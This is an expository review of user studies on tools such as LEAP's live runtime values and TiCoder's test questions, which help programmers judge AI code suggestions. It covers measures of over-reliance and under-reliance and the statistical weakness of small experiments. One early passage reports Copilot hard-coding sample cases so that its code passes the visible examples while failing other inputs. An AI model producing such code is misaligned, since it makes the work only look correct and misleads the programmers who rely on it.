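# User studies of tools that help programmers validate AI code suggestions

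## What validating a code suggestion involves and how experiments measure it

A code suggestion is code that an AI system proposes and a programmer can accept, edit or reject. Validation means deciding whether that code does what the programmer intends, and a validation aid is a tool feature that should make this decision more accurate or reduce the time and effort it takes. Some aids show the values of variables while the program runs. Others ask the programmer about tests, colour the parts of the code that may be wrong, warn of security flaws, or show the steps an AI agent took to produce a change. User studies of validation aids measure whether people judge code better with the aid than without it, and how much time and effort they spend using it.

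Suggestions vary widely in size. In 2022, GitHub Copilot was a kind of autocomplete inside the code editor. When the programmer paused, it showed grey text at the cursor, anything from the end of a line to a whole function, and the programmer could accept it with one keystroke. Chat assistants return blocks of code to paste in. Agents write, run and revise code, then return a finished change that may span many files.

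At any of these sizes the code may be wrong. A language model produces a likely continuation of the request and the surrounding program, and likely code tends to look right even when it is not. Some mistakes crash the program at once, but a silent defect, an error that the visible checks do not reveal, is harder to catch. Tang, Chen and colleagues describe an example in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024). The program had to find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, and Copilot's answer included if statements with the sample cases written into them. Such code can give the right output on the samples and fail on everything else. Sometimes the programmer does not know the right answer either. Scientists often write code to explore data or to simulate things they cannot observe, as O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty point out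 in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

### Checking without an aid

Running the code seems to be the most common check. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each account describes one recent task and how the respondent decided that the AI's output was acceptable. Respondents mentioned running the code in 52.8% of accounts, inspecting its output in 22.5% and reading the code in 19.4%. They mentioned automated tests (a test is an input paired with the result the code should produce) in only 2.8%, asking the assistant to explain its code in another 2.8%, and review by another person in 2.0%. These figures count only the checks that respondents thought to write down, so reading in particular may be more common than 19.4%. Scientists also have less shared infrastructure for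 testing and review than professional software teams do.

How people checked a suggestion varied with the task. Of 88 accounts about debugging, 31 gave running the code as the only check, typically to see whether the original error had gone. For plots, people looked at the plot. One respondent reported reading less and running more as the work grew longer and more complicated. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30), so confidence is poor evidence that someone has checked the code.

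Tang and colleagues recorded the checking as it happened, rather than relying on memory as surveys do. They gave 28 participants, most of them students, three Java programs: the path puzzle, a calculator with buttons, and a system for managing zoo animals. Copilot had written parts of each, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make typical errors. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the faults while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and a plug-in logged their actions in the editor.

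Participants mostly worked with Copilot's code as programmers do with code written by people. Many first read the whole program to understand it, and some then followed its steps in their heads. They ran the program for its output about 7.5 times per task, often after adding statements to print intermediate values, and used the debugger, which pauses a program so that one can step through it, about 2.4 times. The eye-tracking data showed that they repeatedly looked back and forth between the code and the comments beside it. These comments were mainly the prompts given to Copilot, and Tang and colleagues suppose that participants were comparing the code with what the prompt had asked for. When a block contained too many errors, some participants deleted it and wrote their own instead of repairing it.

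The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin. Of the 14 uninformed participants, 11 later reported that they had not realised Copilot wrote it. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.042). Informed participants also reported more effort and spent about 28% less time reading the task instructions. They seemed to search more widely through the code, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.078 for their use of search and navigation commands).

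It is less clear what they looked at instead. Tang and colleagues conclude that informed participants attended more to the prompts, but the ratio they report, time on code divided by time on comments, was higher in the informed group, which suggests the opposite. The evidence for the gain in repairs is also weak, because the p-value was just under 0.05 in a study with 28 people and many comparisons. Every subroutine that counted contained at least one bug, so a participant who distrusted everything would have done well, and the experiment cannot show whether the same information would lead people to discard correct code.

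*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured how much time programmers spend validating suggestions. In the study, 21 programmers at a large organisation spent about 12 minutes each on a coding task with Copilot, then immediately watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing throughout. Thinking about and verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. All Copilot-specific activities, which also include writing prompts and waiting for suggestions, took 51.5%. Eleven of the 21 had never used Copilot before, and the study used the August 2022 version, so the exact shares can't be assumed to hold for agents. No one did the tasks without Copilot, so the figures don't show whether the time was well spent.

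Mozannar and colleagues also found that programmers often accept a suggestion first and check it later. They may want to see the code with syntax colouring, or to find out where a run of one-line suggestions is heading. The study counted 61 such episodes. The average verification time for these suggestions rose from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds when it included checking after acceptance. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted in this way, against 18% of those they had verified beforehand. The keystroke that accepts a suggestion is therefore a poor marker of the programmer's decision, and experiments in this field should look at the code that the programmer finally keeps.

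### The four outcomes of a decision

A programmer makes a good decision by accepting a correct suggestion or rejecting a wrong one. Accepting a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one, or failing to use it, is under-reliance. Experimenters usually measure over-reliance as a share of the wrong suggestions and under-reliance as a share of the correct ones.

A hypothetical programmer sees 20 suggestions, 10 correct and 10 wrong, without an aid, and then sees 20 comparable suggestions with the aid.

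| | Correct suggestions (10) | Wrong suggestions (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without the aid | 9 | 5 |
| Rejected without the aid | 1 | 5 |
| Accepted with the aid | 8 | 2 |
| Rejected with the aid | 2 | 8 |

Without the aid, the programmer makes the right decision 14 times out of 20 (9 + 5), an accuracy of 70%. With it, the programmer is right 16 times (8 + 8), or 80%. Over-reliance falls from 50% to 20%, while under-reliance rises from 10% to 20%. The aid has made the programmer better at spotting bad code but also more likely to reject good code, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

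Whether that trade is worth making depends on how many suggestions are wrong. If the rates stay the same but only 10 suggestions in 100 are wrong, the programmer gets 86 decisions right without the aid (81 correct suggestions accepted and 5 wrong ones rejected) but only 80 with it (72 and 8). At these rates, the aid improves accuracy only when more than a quarter of the suggestions are wrong. This complicates laboratory studies, because experimenters have to include plenty of faulty code to measure anything in an hour, often by using seeded defects, which are errors added on purpose. Accuracy also treats both mistakes as equally bad, although a needless rejection may lead to only a few minutes of rewriting, while a missed bug may do much more harm.

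### Study designs and what they measure

In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition, and the researchers compare the groups. Tang's experiment used this design, with 14 people told about Copilot and 14 not told. It suits questions where experiencing one condition would affect how participants behave in the other, as it would here, because people can't forget having learned where the code came from. Its weakness is that programmers differ greatly in skill, so when groups are small, one may by chance get more of the skilled programmers.

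In a within-subjects design, each participant works both with and without the aid. Comparing participants with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in skill, so the experiment needs fewer people. But participants learn and tire as they go, and validating a piece of code once affects how they would validate it again. Researchers therefore vary the order of the conditions and use different tasks of similar difficulty, though the tasks may not be as similar as intended. Some experiments combine within-subjects and between-subjects designs. In one study in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), every participant worked for both a low and a high bonus, in random order, but saw only one of two versions of the AI.

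Besides correctness and time, many studies record workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure), how well they think they performed, how much effort they needed and how frustrated they felt. The score measures perceived workload, which may differ from the effort a person actually spent. A higher score is not always worse. The informed participants in Tang's study reported more effort and fixed more bugs, and an aid may reduce effort because people have stopped checking.

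Trust ratings have a similar problem, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Wang, Cheng and colleagues insist on this distinction in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024). One of the 17 developers they interviewed trusted Copilot, even though they recognised that its code might not compile or run correctly, because the code was easy to fix afterwards. A high trust score from that developer would not measure how often they let a wrong suggestion through.

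People's preferences can even conflict with their performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with interfaces that force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Mozannar and colleagues cite a study of 24 people who clearly preferred working with Copilot, although it did not significantly reduce the time they took.

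The acceptance rate is perhaps the most tempting substitute because tools can log it automatically. In the invented example, it drops from 70% to 50% as decisions improve, so a company that tracked only this rate would conclude that the aid had made things worse. The rate is also inflated when programmers accept suggestions first and check them later. Mozannar and colleagues propose counting the accepted suggestions that remain in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. This is a better measure, but code with a silent defect is as likely to remain after ten minutes as correct code.

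### Why people skip the check

Programmers accept wrong code without checking it properly, despite the problems it can cause. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is largely a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, not necessarily consciously, and skip it when it doesn't seem worthwhile. Another explanation is that people habitually defer to machines or take any explanation as a sign of competence.

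A rough inequality, simpler than anything in their paper, expresses the idea. Let p be the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the cost of letting it through and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

If one suggestion in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of errors and a missed error loses the programmer half an hour, then checking saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes per suggestion on average. A rational programmer will therefore check if it takes one minute but not if it takes five. A validation aid that makes checking faster should lead to more checking and, if the checks catch errors, to less over-reliance. The same reasoning explains some under-reliance, because a programmer who finds that checking takes longer than writing the code will reject a suggestion unread.

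Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When its answer was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so participants could discover the mistake by following it. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. When the same path was given as written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace onto the maze themselves, participants over-relied about as much as those who got no explanation.

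Two further results fit this account. Over-reliance fell to zero when the highlighting changed colour after the path crossed a wall, although only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent, as expected if people weigh the stakes.

Programming differs from the maze task in these experiments, which had one right exit and perfect explanations that always exposed the error to anyone who looked. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to generative tasks, where there may be no single correct answer. An editor that shows runtime values beside the code can make checking easier, but programmers will see an error only if they pick an input that triggers it and know what the result should have been. In the terms of the inequality, an aid can lower c but leave d small, so that the programmer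 checks more often, sees nothing wrong, and accepts the bad code with more confidence.

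## Live runtime values beside the suggested code

An ordinary run of a suggestion shows only what the program prints. To see what happened during the run, a programmer has to add print statements or step through the code in a debugger, and repeat this for each suggestion. Live programming removes most of this work. The editor runs the program after every change and continuously displays its runtime values, which are the values its variables and expressions hold during the run. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a display helps people judge AI suggestions. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that programmers skimmed suggestions more often than they ran them, because running took longer. However, O'Brien's respondents mentioned running the code more than any other check.

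### How LEAP works

The team built LEAP (Live Exploration of AI-Generated Programs), an editor for Python. It combines a panel of alternative suggestions, like the one in Copilot, with Projection Boxes, a live display that team member Sorin Lerner published in 2020. Projection Boxes runs the program in the background and draws a box next to each line that ran, with the values of the variables at that point. On its project page, UC San Diego describes the central idea as starting from everything that happens in the program and choosing which part to display. *Live Exploration of AI-Generated Programs* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a first preprint on the LEAP experiment, explains that LEAP's boxes show only the variables that a line has changed, to avoid overloading the user. Programmers can print any others they want to see.

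A programmer describes the code they want in a comment and adds a test input, such as a call to the function with example data. They then press two keys, and within seconds a panel opens with five suggestions from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Clicking a suggestion's Preview button inserts it into the program and fills the boxes with the values that the test input produces. The programmer can edit the code and watch the values change, preview another suggestion in its place, accept the code or remove it.

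One task from the experiment asks for the most frequent bigram (a pair of adjacent letters) in a piece of text. If several are tied, the program should return the one that comes first alphabetically. In the team's walkthrough, a biologist wants to do this for a strand of DNA. She previews a suggestion that counts every bigram and then searches the counts for the highest, which is roughly how she would have done it.

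A shorter, invented string shows what can go wrong. The string agatctcag contains ag and tc twice each, and ga, at, ct and ca once each, so the right answer is ag. Suppose the suggested loop goes through the bigrams in the order in which they first appeared, and updates its answer whenever it meets a count at least as high as the highest so far. The live values beside the loop would then be:

| Bigram | Count | Answer so far |
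|---|---|---|
| ag | 2 | ag |
| ga | 1 | ag |
| at | 1 | ag |
| tc | 2 | tc |
| ct | 1 | tc |
| ca | 1 | tc |

The function returns tc. Given only that result, the programmer would have to count the bigrams by hand to find the mistake. The boxes show that two bigrams have a count of 2 and that the answer changes from ag to tc at the second one.

Intermediate values can help even when the final result is correct. If the loop updated its answer only for a strictly higher count, it would correctly return ag for this string, but only because ag appears before tc. For tctcagag, where both bigrams also appear twice but tc comes first, it would return tc instead of ag. The programmer couldn't detect this defect from the first string's output, but seeing the tied counts might make them wonder how the code handles ties. The display doesn't mark the tie as a problem, though, so they would still have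 to remember the alphabetical rule, and a test string without a tie wouldn't expose the defect.

In the walkthrough, the biologist notices the tie and previews another suggestion, which crashes. She returns to the one she had and decides to collect the tied bigrams in a list, sort it and return the first. She doesn't remember how to sort a list in Python, so she tries several versions until the boxes show the right result. Ferdowsi and colleagues observed each of these steps in at least some of their participants.

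### The experiment

The between-subjects study had 17 participants: six undergraduates, nine graduate students and two professional engineers. Seven had never used an AI assistant. Eight people worked with live values (the live group). The other nine used the same editor without the boxes and had to click a Run button to see what the program printed (the Run group). The team assigned people to the groups at random while balancing their experience with Python and AI assistants.

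Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks with fixed suggestions. One was Bigram, described above. In the other, Pandas, named after a Python library for working with tables, they had to compute statistics about dogs of three sizes from a table with some missing entries. Everyone judged the same five suggestions for each task, which the team had collected by prompting Copilot and LEAP in slightly different ways. Two of the Pandas suggestions were correct and none of the Bigram ones were, though four of the Bigram suggestions failed only on ties. Participants could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, but they couldn't ask for new ones or consult documentation.

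Each participant then did one of two open tasks, either applying a set of rewriting rules to a string or drawing a chart from experimental data. They could prompt the assistant however they liked, which was more realistic but made participants harder to compare because they saw different suggestions. The main results come from the fixed tasks.

In Bigram, participants had to notice that the suggestions were wrong and then write something better, so the correctness of the final program alone would have been a poor measure of their judgement. The researchers therefore watched the recordings to see whether each participant believed their code was correct, and compared this with whether it was. They counted a validation as successful if the participant submitted a correct program, or identified the fault but ran out of time while fixing it. They counted submitting a wrong program without noticing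 the error as over-reliance, and running out of time while still checking the suggestions as under-reliance.

| Task and group | Correct program | Ran out of time fixing a known fault | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram, live (8 people) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bigram, Run (9 people) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Pandas, live (8 people) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pandas, Run (9 people) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

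All six failures occurred in the Run group. They came from five people, because one participant over-relied in Bigram and under-relied in Pandas.

The three participants who over-relied on the AI accepted a suggestion that mishandled ties. One never ran the code. The other two each tested a single suggestion on the given input and overlooked that two bigrams had the same count. One of these two also trusted an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

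The three participants who under-relied did try to run the Pandas suggestions, but found it laborious. One ran several without adding print statements, and saw a result only from the one that already printed it. Another added a print statement to every suggestion in turn and lost track of which ones had looked promising. The third tried to combine several suggestions into one solution by printing parts of each, and ran out of time. These accounts fit the idea that easier checks lead to better decisions, but they also suggest that a simpler aid might have been enough. An editor that automatically printed the final table from each suggestion would have solved much of the problem in Pandas without showing any intermediate values.

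### Could the difference be due to chance?

A difference of none against three could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Ferdowsi and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, and reported p = 0.206 for each task.

To derive this figure, suppose that live values made no difference, so that the same three people would have failed Bigram in whichever group they landed. There are 680 ways to choose three people out of 17 (17 × 16 × 15 / 6). In 84 of these, all three belong to the Run group (9 × 8 × 7 / 6), which is what happened. In another 56, all three belong to the live group (8 × 7 × 6 / 6). The remaining 540 ways divide the three between the groups. The two-sided test adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than the observed one. Both of the mixed results (two in one group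 and one in the other) are more likely than that, so only the two extreme ones count:

p = (84 + 56) / 680 = 0.206.

If the display had no effect, a result at least this lopsided would turn up about one time in five. The same is true for Pandas, where the numbers are identical. Even if four people in the Run group had failed a task and nobody in the live group had, p would have been 0.082. Five failures in the Run group would have been needed to bring p below 0.05.

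Counting people instead of tasks makes the evidence look stronger, but this choice is appealing mainly because the results are already known, and it combines two opposite errors. None of the eight people in the live group failed either task, while five of the nine in the Run group failed at least one (p = 0.029 on the same test).

The result also depends on how the researchers classified a few sessions. Ferdowsi and colleagues reported in the first preprint that two people in the Run group ran out of time on Pandas, but in the published paper they reported three. With two failures, p would be 0.47. The researchers classified the sessions from video, and they almost certainly knew who had live values because the boxes were on the screen.

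Zero failures in eight attempts isn't strong evidence of a low failure rate either. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to about 37%, so the live group's true rate could be as high as the Run group's 33% on each task.

The way people found the Bigram fault is perhaps better evidence for the display than the number of failures. In the live group, five of the eight noticed the tied counts among the intermediate values, and the other three found the problem by reading the code or trying their own test cases. In the Run group, excluding one person who wrote the program from scratch, one of eight found it through intermediate values. The difference is still inconclusive (Fisher's test, p = 0.12), but it is what one would expect if the boxes worked as intended.

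Ferdowsi and colleagues state in their abstract that live programming "can mitigate" over-reliance and under-reliance. This is defensible if it means that the display could plausibly do so, since all the failures point towards such an effect and the recordings suggest how it might work. In their discussion, however, they conclude that making code easier to run leads to more accurate judgements. The display may well improve decisions, but the experiment can't establish this because it doesn't rule out that the display makes no difference.

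### Time, reading and workload

The live group did not work significantly faster. Their median time was 35 seconds shorter in Pandas (p = 0.664) and 3 minutes 51 seconds longer in Bigram (p = 0.583). The Bigram difference is partly due to the live group's better checking, because some of the Run group finished early by submitting a wrong program. When the researchers excluded people with wrong solutions, the live group was 10 seconds faster.

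Confidence didn't differ significantly either. In Bigram, the typical member of the Run group strongly agreed that their code was correct on the given input, while the typical member of the live group agreed (p = 0.097). If this difference is real, the Run group was more confident even though it submitted all the wrong programs.

Ferdowsi and colleagues used time in the suggestion panel as a proxy for time spent reading the code. The live group spent a smaller share of their time there, with medians of 14% against 30% for the Run group in the Pandas task (p = 0.02) and 25% against 37% in the Bigram task (p = 0.14). The differences in the open tasks were not significant, and the two groups were nearly equal in the chart task (8.1% against 8.7%). The measure is crude because a previewed suggestion can also be read in the editor, so someone who previews suggestions early will spend less time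 in the panel without necessarily reading less.

A much larger experiment supports the idea that live values save time on some kinds of checking. Huang, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Using a Live Programming Environment*, compared Projection Boxes with a Run button among 237 students in an introductory Python course, who did not use AI suggestions. Students finished 5 of 19 tasks and subtasks significantly faster with the boxes and none significantly slower. The two tasks with the clearest differences involved following several variables through a loop. Mean times on these were 2.33 minutes with the boxes and 3.65 with the Run button for one task, and 4.19 and 5.91 for the other. Test scores after the lab sessions were the same for both tools. The boxes therefore seem to make it quicker to trace what code does, which is one part of validation, but the students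 did not have to decide whether someone else's code was acceptable.

The LEAP participants also rated their workload after each fixed task on five NASA-TLX scales from 1 to 7. On all five, a higher score is worse, and for performance it means that the person felt less successful. In Bigram there were no significant differences. In Pandas the live group had significantly lower scores on four of the five scales. The table gives the medians from the preprint:

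| Pandas workload | Live group | Run group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.5 | 5 | 0.039 |
| Hurry | 2 | 2 | not significant |
| Performance | 2 | 3 | 0.048 |
| Effort | 2 | 4 | 0.015 |
| Frustration | 1 | 3 | 0.0004 |

Five scales and two tasks make ten comparisons. If the display had no effect on any of them and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.005. Only the p-value for frustration is below that. Holm's method is less strict, but it also leaves only frustration significant, because the next smallest p-value, 0.015, is above its threshold of 0.05 / 9 = 0.0056.

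The frustration result is striking for such a small study. According to the preprint, everyone in the live group rated their frustration at 1 or 2, and everyone in the Run group rated it at 3, 4 or 5. Each participant saw only one version of the editor, so they weren't favoring the one with more features. The lower scores for mental demand, effort and performance are weak evidence at best.

The performance scores in Bigram went slightly the other way, with a median of 3 in the live group and 2 in the Run group. Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute this to the people with live values who ran out of time while fixing the program and so knew they had failed, while the people who submitted wrong programs did not know. A workload questionnaire would in this case favour the group that made worse decisions.

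### Where live values help, and where they don't

The aid worked best in the Pandas task, where participants only needed the right result for one table. Many were unfamiliar with the library and learned little from reading the code, but the live group could preview a suggestion and check its output. Five of them added small calculations to check the numbers. Participants saw Bigram as different because the function had to work for any text. Correct values for one string are only limited evidence that it does, and both groups spent more time reading the code.

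Like the Pandas task, the chart task relied on a library, yet the groups spent about the same share of their time in the panel. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that the finished chart already showed what each line of code had done, so people with a Run button could check the code just as easily. Live intermediate values are useful mainly when the final output doesn't show what each step did.

LEAP also needs a complete program that runs and a small input to test it with. The function for counting bigrams meets these conditions because it depends on nothing else and can be tested with a dozen letters. A change to a large web application may need a database, a logged-in user and a particular sequence of clicks before the relevant line runs. If the code sends messages or deletes records, programmers wouldn't want the editor to run it after each keystroke. When a loop runs thousands of times,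 the programmer has to find the informative values among thousands. Ferdowsi and colleagues acknowledge these problems and propose that AI could generate the test inputs, fill in missing values and select what to display.

Live values are also hard to show for unfinished code. UC San Diego's project page describes loops for which no test input produces useful values until the programmer has written the whole loop. To address this, the researchers let the programmer make up values for the start of one iteration. Building such displays for each programming language also takes work, which *LiveRec* (2024) tries to reduce by reusing the standard interfaces that editors already use to communicate with debuggers.

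Live values may have helped more people notice a wrong suggestion, but they did little to help people repair it. Everyone in the live group recognised that the Bigram suggestions were wrong, but only four of the eight had a correct program after ten minutes, compared with four of the nine in the Run group. The boxes give immediate feedback on an attempted repair, which is useful to someone trying out ways to sort a list, but they don't show what to try. This weakness may be smaller in ordinary work, where people can look things up or ask the assistant for a corrected version. Participants in the study could do neither, and several said they would have liked to.

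No published study seems to have replicated the LEAP experiment with more people or newer models. Work on live displays continues, for example in *SpaceTime Programming* (2026), a system for exploring code together with its execution. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) introduces a different kind of validation aid, in which users answer questions about what the program should do with the help of highlighted documentation instead of the code. Its evaluation covers 30 finance papers and 1,140 general programming tasks, but only eight people took part in the main user study. A language model simulated the user in the large-scale evaluation because using real people throughout would have been too expensive.

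## Answering questions about tests before seeing the code

With LEAP, programmers had to choose the test input themselves, and a poor choice could hide the fault. TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, chooses inputs for them. The programmer says what the code should do with each input, and TiCoder discards the suggestions that behave differently before showing the rest. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* and tested it with a simulated user. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) then tested it with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*.

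### How TiCoder chooses its questions

Both papers use an example from MBPP, a set of short Python problems for testing language models. The task is to write a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". Lahiri and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify how many sequences there may be, or whether the whole string has to follow the pattern. MBPP's own solution requires the whole string to be exactly two sequences joined with an underscore, so it returns true for aa_bb and false for aa_bb_cc. A model could reasonably write code that accepts both.

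TiCoder has a language model write candidate programs and, separately, tests. It runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass which tests. It then asks the user about one of the tests, for example whether the function should return true for aa_bb_cc. If the user says yes, TiCoder removes every candidate that returns anything else. If the user says no, it removes every candidate that returns true. The user can also answer that the result is undefined, as it is for a square-root function given −4, in which case TiCoder removes nothing.

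A user who wants exactly two sequences would reject aa_bb_cc and accept aa_bb, and may only then notice that the request was vague. After a set number of questions, TiCoder lists the remaining candidates, starting with those that pass the most generated tests. It also returns the approved tests, which the user can rerun whenever the code changes.

The choice of question matters because people will answer only a few. TiCoder picks the test that divides the remaining candidates most evenly, using this score:

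score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group,

where one group contains the candidates that pass the test and the other those that fail it. With five candidates, the score works out as follows:

| Candidates that pass | Candidates that fail | Score | Removed if the user says yes | Removed if the user says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
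| 5 | 0 | 0/5 = 0 | 0 | 5 |

The 2–3 split is the safest choice because either answer removes at least two candidates. If every question split the candidates evenly, five questions would cut 100 candidates to about three. To test how much the score helps, Lahiri and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of test. After five questions to a simulated user, the top-ranked program was correct for 71.9% of the MBPP problems with random tests and 85.9% with the score.

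The score doesn't depend on which candidates are right. The papers' walkthrough has three candidates: one wrongly allows a capital letter at the start, one wrongly allows more than two sequences, and one is correct. Both wrong candidates return true for aa_bb_cc, so answering no to that test removes them both. Another test, which only the capital-letter candidate passes, has the same score of 0.5, but answering no to it removes only that candidate.

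Crashes can also lead to a wasted question, because the score excludes candidates that crash. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a test that gives an empty list to a function that needs a non-empty one. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The test scored 8/11 = 0.73, the highest of any test, but the right answer was "undefined", which removes no candidates.

The tests come from a language model, so their expected results may be wrong. This does little harm if the user notices and answers "no", since that answer is also informative. The 2022 version also runs each test input through every candidate and turns each result into a new test. If any candidate handles the input correctly, at least one of these tests will have the right expected result.

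Fakhoury and colleagues compared two versions of the tool. In the pass/fail version, the user judges a complete test. In the output version, the user sees only the input and supplies the expected result, which can remove more candidates. Suppose five candidates return 0, 1, 3, 3 and 5 for some input, and the right answer is 0. Rejecting a test that expects 3 leaves three candidates, while typing 0 leaves only the correct one. For a function that returns only true or false, the two versions are equally informative. The pass/fail version also works for tests without a simple result to type in, such as a check that a sequence of operations leaves a data structure in the right state.

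### The study with 15 programmers

Six participants worked in industry and nine in academia, although *Intent Formalization* (2026), a later paper that restates the findings, describes all 15 as professional developers. Each participant did three tasks adapted from MBPP: the underscore function, a function to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list (counting from 0), and a function to find the largest product of a run of adjacent, increasing numbers.

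Each task had five suggestions, one correct and four wrong. The correct one came from MBPP, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the others, so their errors were typical of a model rather than planted deliberately. Participants had up to 15 minutes to decide whether any suggestion was correct and, if so, which one. They could copy the code into their own editor and run it, but they couldn't change the request or submit edited code.

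The experiment compared three assistants. The plain assistant showed all five suggestions in random order. The other two, the pass/fail and output versions of TiCoder, first asked participants about two tests. Participants who answered correctly then saw only three or four suggestions, and the tests stayed on the screen. Each participant used all three assistants, one per task. The researchers rotated the pairings of task and assistant and randomised the order.

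| | Plain | Pass/fail | Output | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% | pass/fail above plain (p = 0.001) |
| Time in seconds | 327.7 | 284.2 | 253.9 | none |
| Total workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 | pass/fail (p = 0.007) and output (p = 0.012) below plain |
| Mental demand (0–20) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 | pass/fail (p = 0.001) and output (p = 0.004) below plain |
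| Effort (0–20) | 11.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 | pass/fail (p = 0.02) and output (p = 0.014) below plain |
| Stress (0–20) | 8.3 | 3.8 | 6.4 | pass/fail below plain (p = 0.02) |
| Pace (0–20) | 8.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | output below plain (p = 0.04) |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |

The p-values come from mixed-effects models, which are regressions that estimate the assistant's effect while accounting for differences in people's skill and task difficulty. The researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons between assistants. Compared with the plain assistant, the pass/fail version more than doubled the share of correct judgements and lowered workload scores, and answering the questions didn't noticeably lengthen the task. The output version also lowered workload, but its gain in correctness was not significant. People were equally confident with either version of TiCoder, although they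 made more mistakes with the output version.

The design should have given 15 attempts with each assistant, but no whole number out of 15 gives the averages of 84% or 64%. The figures fit 6 correct out of 15 for the plain assistant, 11 out of 13 for the pass/fail version and 11 out of 17 for the output version, so the rotation was probably not quite balanced. Fisher's test on 6 out of 15 against 11 out of 13 gives p = 0.02. The test is cruder than the published model because it ignores that the same people used both assistants, but it also suggests that the pass/fail version's gain was not just luck. The evidence is therefore stronger than for LEAP.

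Fakhoury and colleagues count both choosing a wrong suggestion and rejecting a correct one as mistakes, so their percentages don't separate over-reliance from under-reliance. The mistakes they describe among people using the plain assistant are mostly over-reliance. In the underscore task, three people using this assistant failed, and each picked a different wrong suggestion. One hadn't run any of the code, and the other two had written tests that didn't expose the error.

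### Better judgement or fewer wrong suggestions?

TiCoder might help because people judge the code better, or because they have fewer wrong suggestions to choose from. Someone who guesses has a 20% chance of picking the correct suggestion out of five, but a 25% chance if TiCoder has removed one wrong suggestion and a 33% chance if it has removed two.

Judging by a rough calculation, removing wrong suggestions probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With the plain assistant, 40% of attempts were correct. Suppose the other 60% were spread evenly over the four wrong suggestions, 15% each, and that removing a suggestion doesn't change the relative appeal of the others. Then 40 / 85 = 47% of attempts would be correct with one wrong suggestion removed, and 40 / 70 = 57% with two removed, both well below 84%. The even spread is an assumption, but the individual mistakes that the researchers describe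 for the plain assistant did fall on different suggestions. Removal could still explain the whole gain if TiCoder removed the most tempting suggestions.

The tests may also have helped people understand the task. In the product task, participants with the plain assistant struggled with the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence". The interviewer answered their questions but avoided giving examples, and one participant had to make one up to ask what the phrase meant. People using TiCoder already had tests they could refer to. Showing two worked examples next to the plain assistant's five suggestions might have had much of the same effect, without asking users any questions or removing any suggestions.

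To separate these causes, the experiment would have needed two more conditions. In one, participants would answer the questions but still see all five suggestions. In the other, they would see only three or four suggestions and no tests. Without these conditions, the study shows that the combination worked better than a plain list, but not which part was responsible.

The study tested whether people who already know what the code should do can find code that does it. It doesn't show that the questions resolve vague requests, because the researchers wanted participants to understand the tasks. They let participants ask about the instructions, and they had reworded the underscore task to ask for "two sequences of lowercase letters joined with a single underscore", which removes the main ambiguity.

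### When the user gives a wrong answer

In the missing-number task, one question used the list [1, 2, 4, 6], for which the right answer is 0 because the count starts there. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the expected result approved it. When participants had to type the result themselves in the output version, half of them typed 3.

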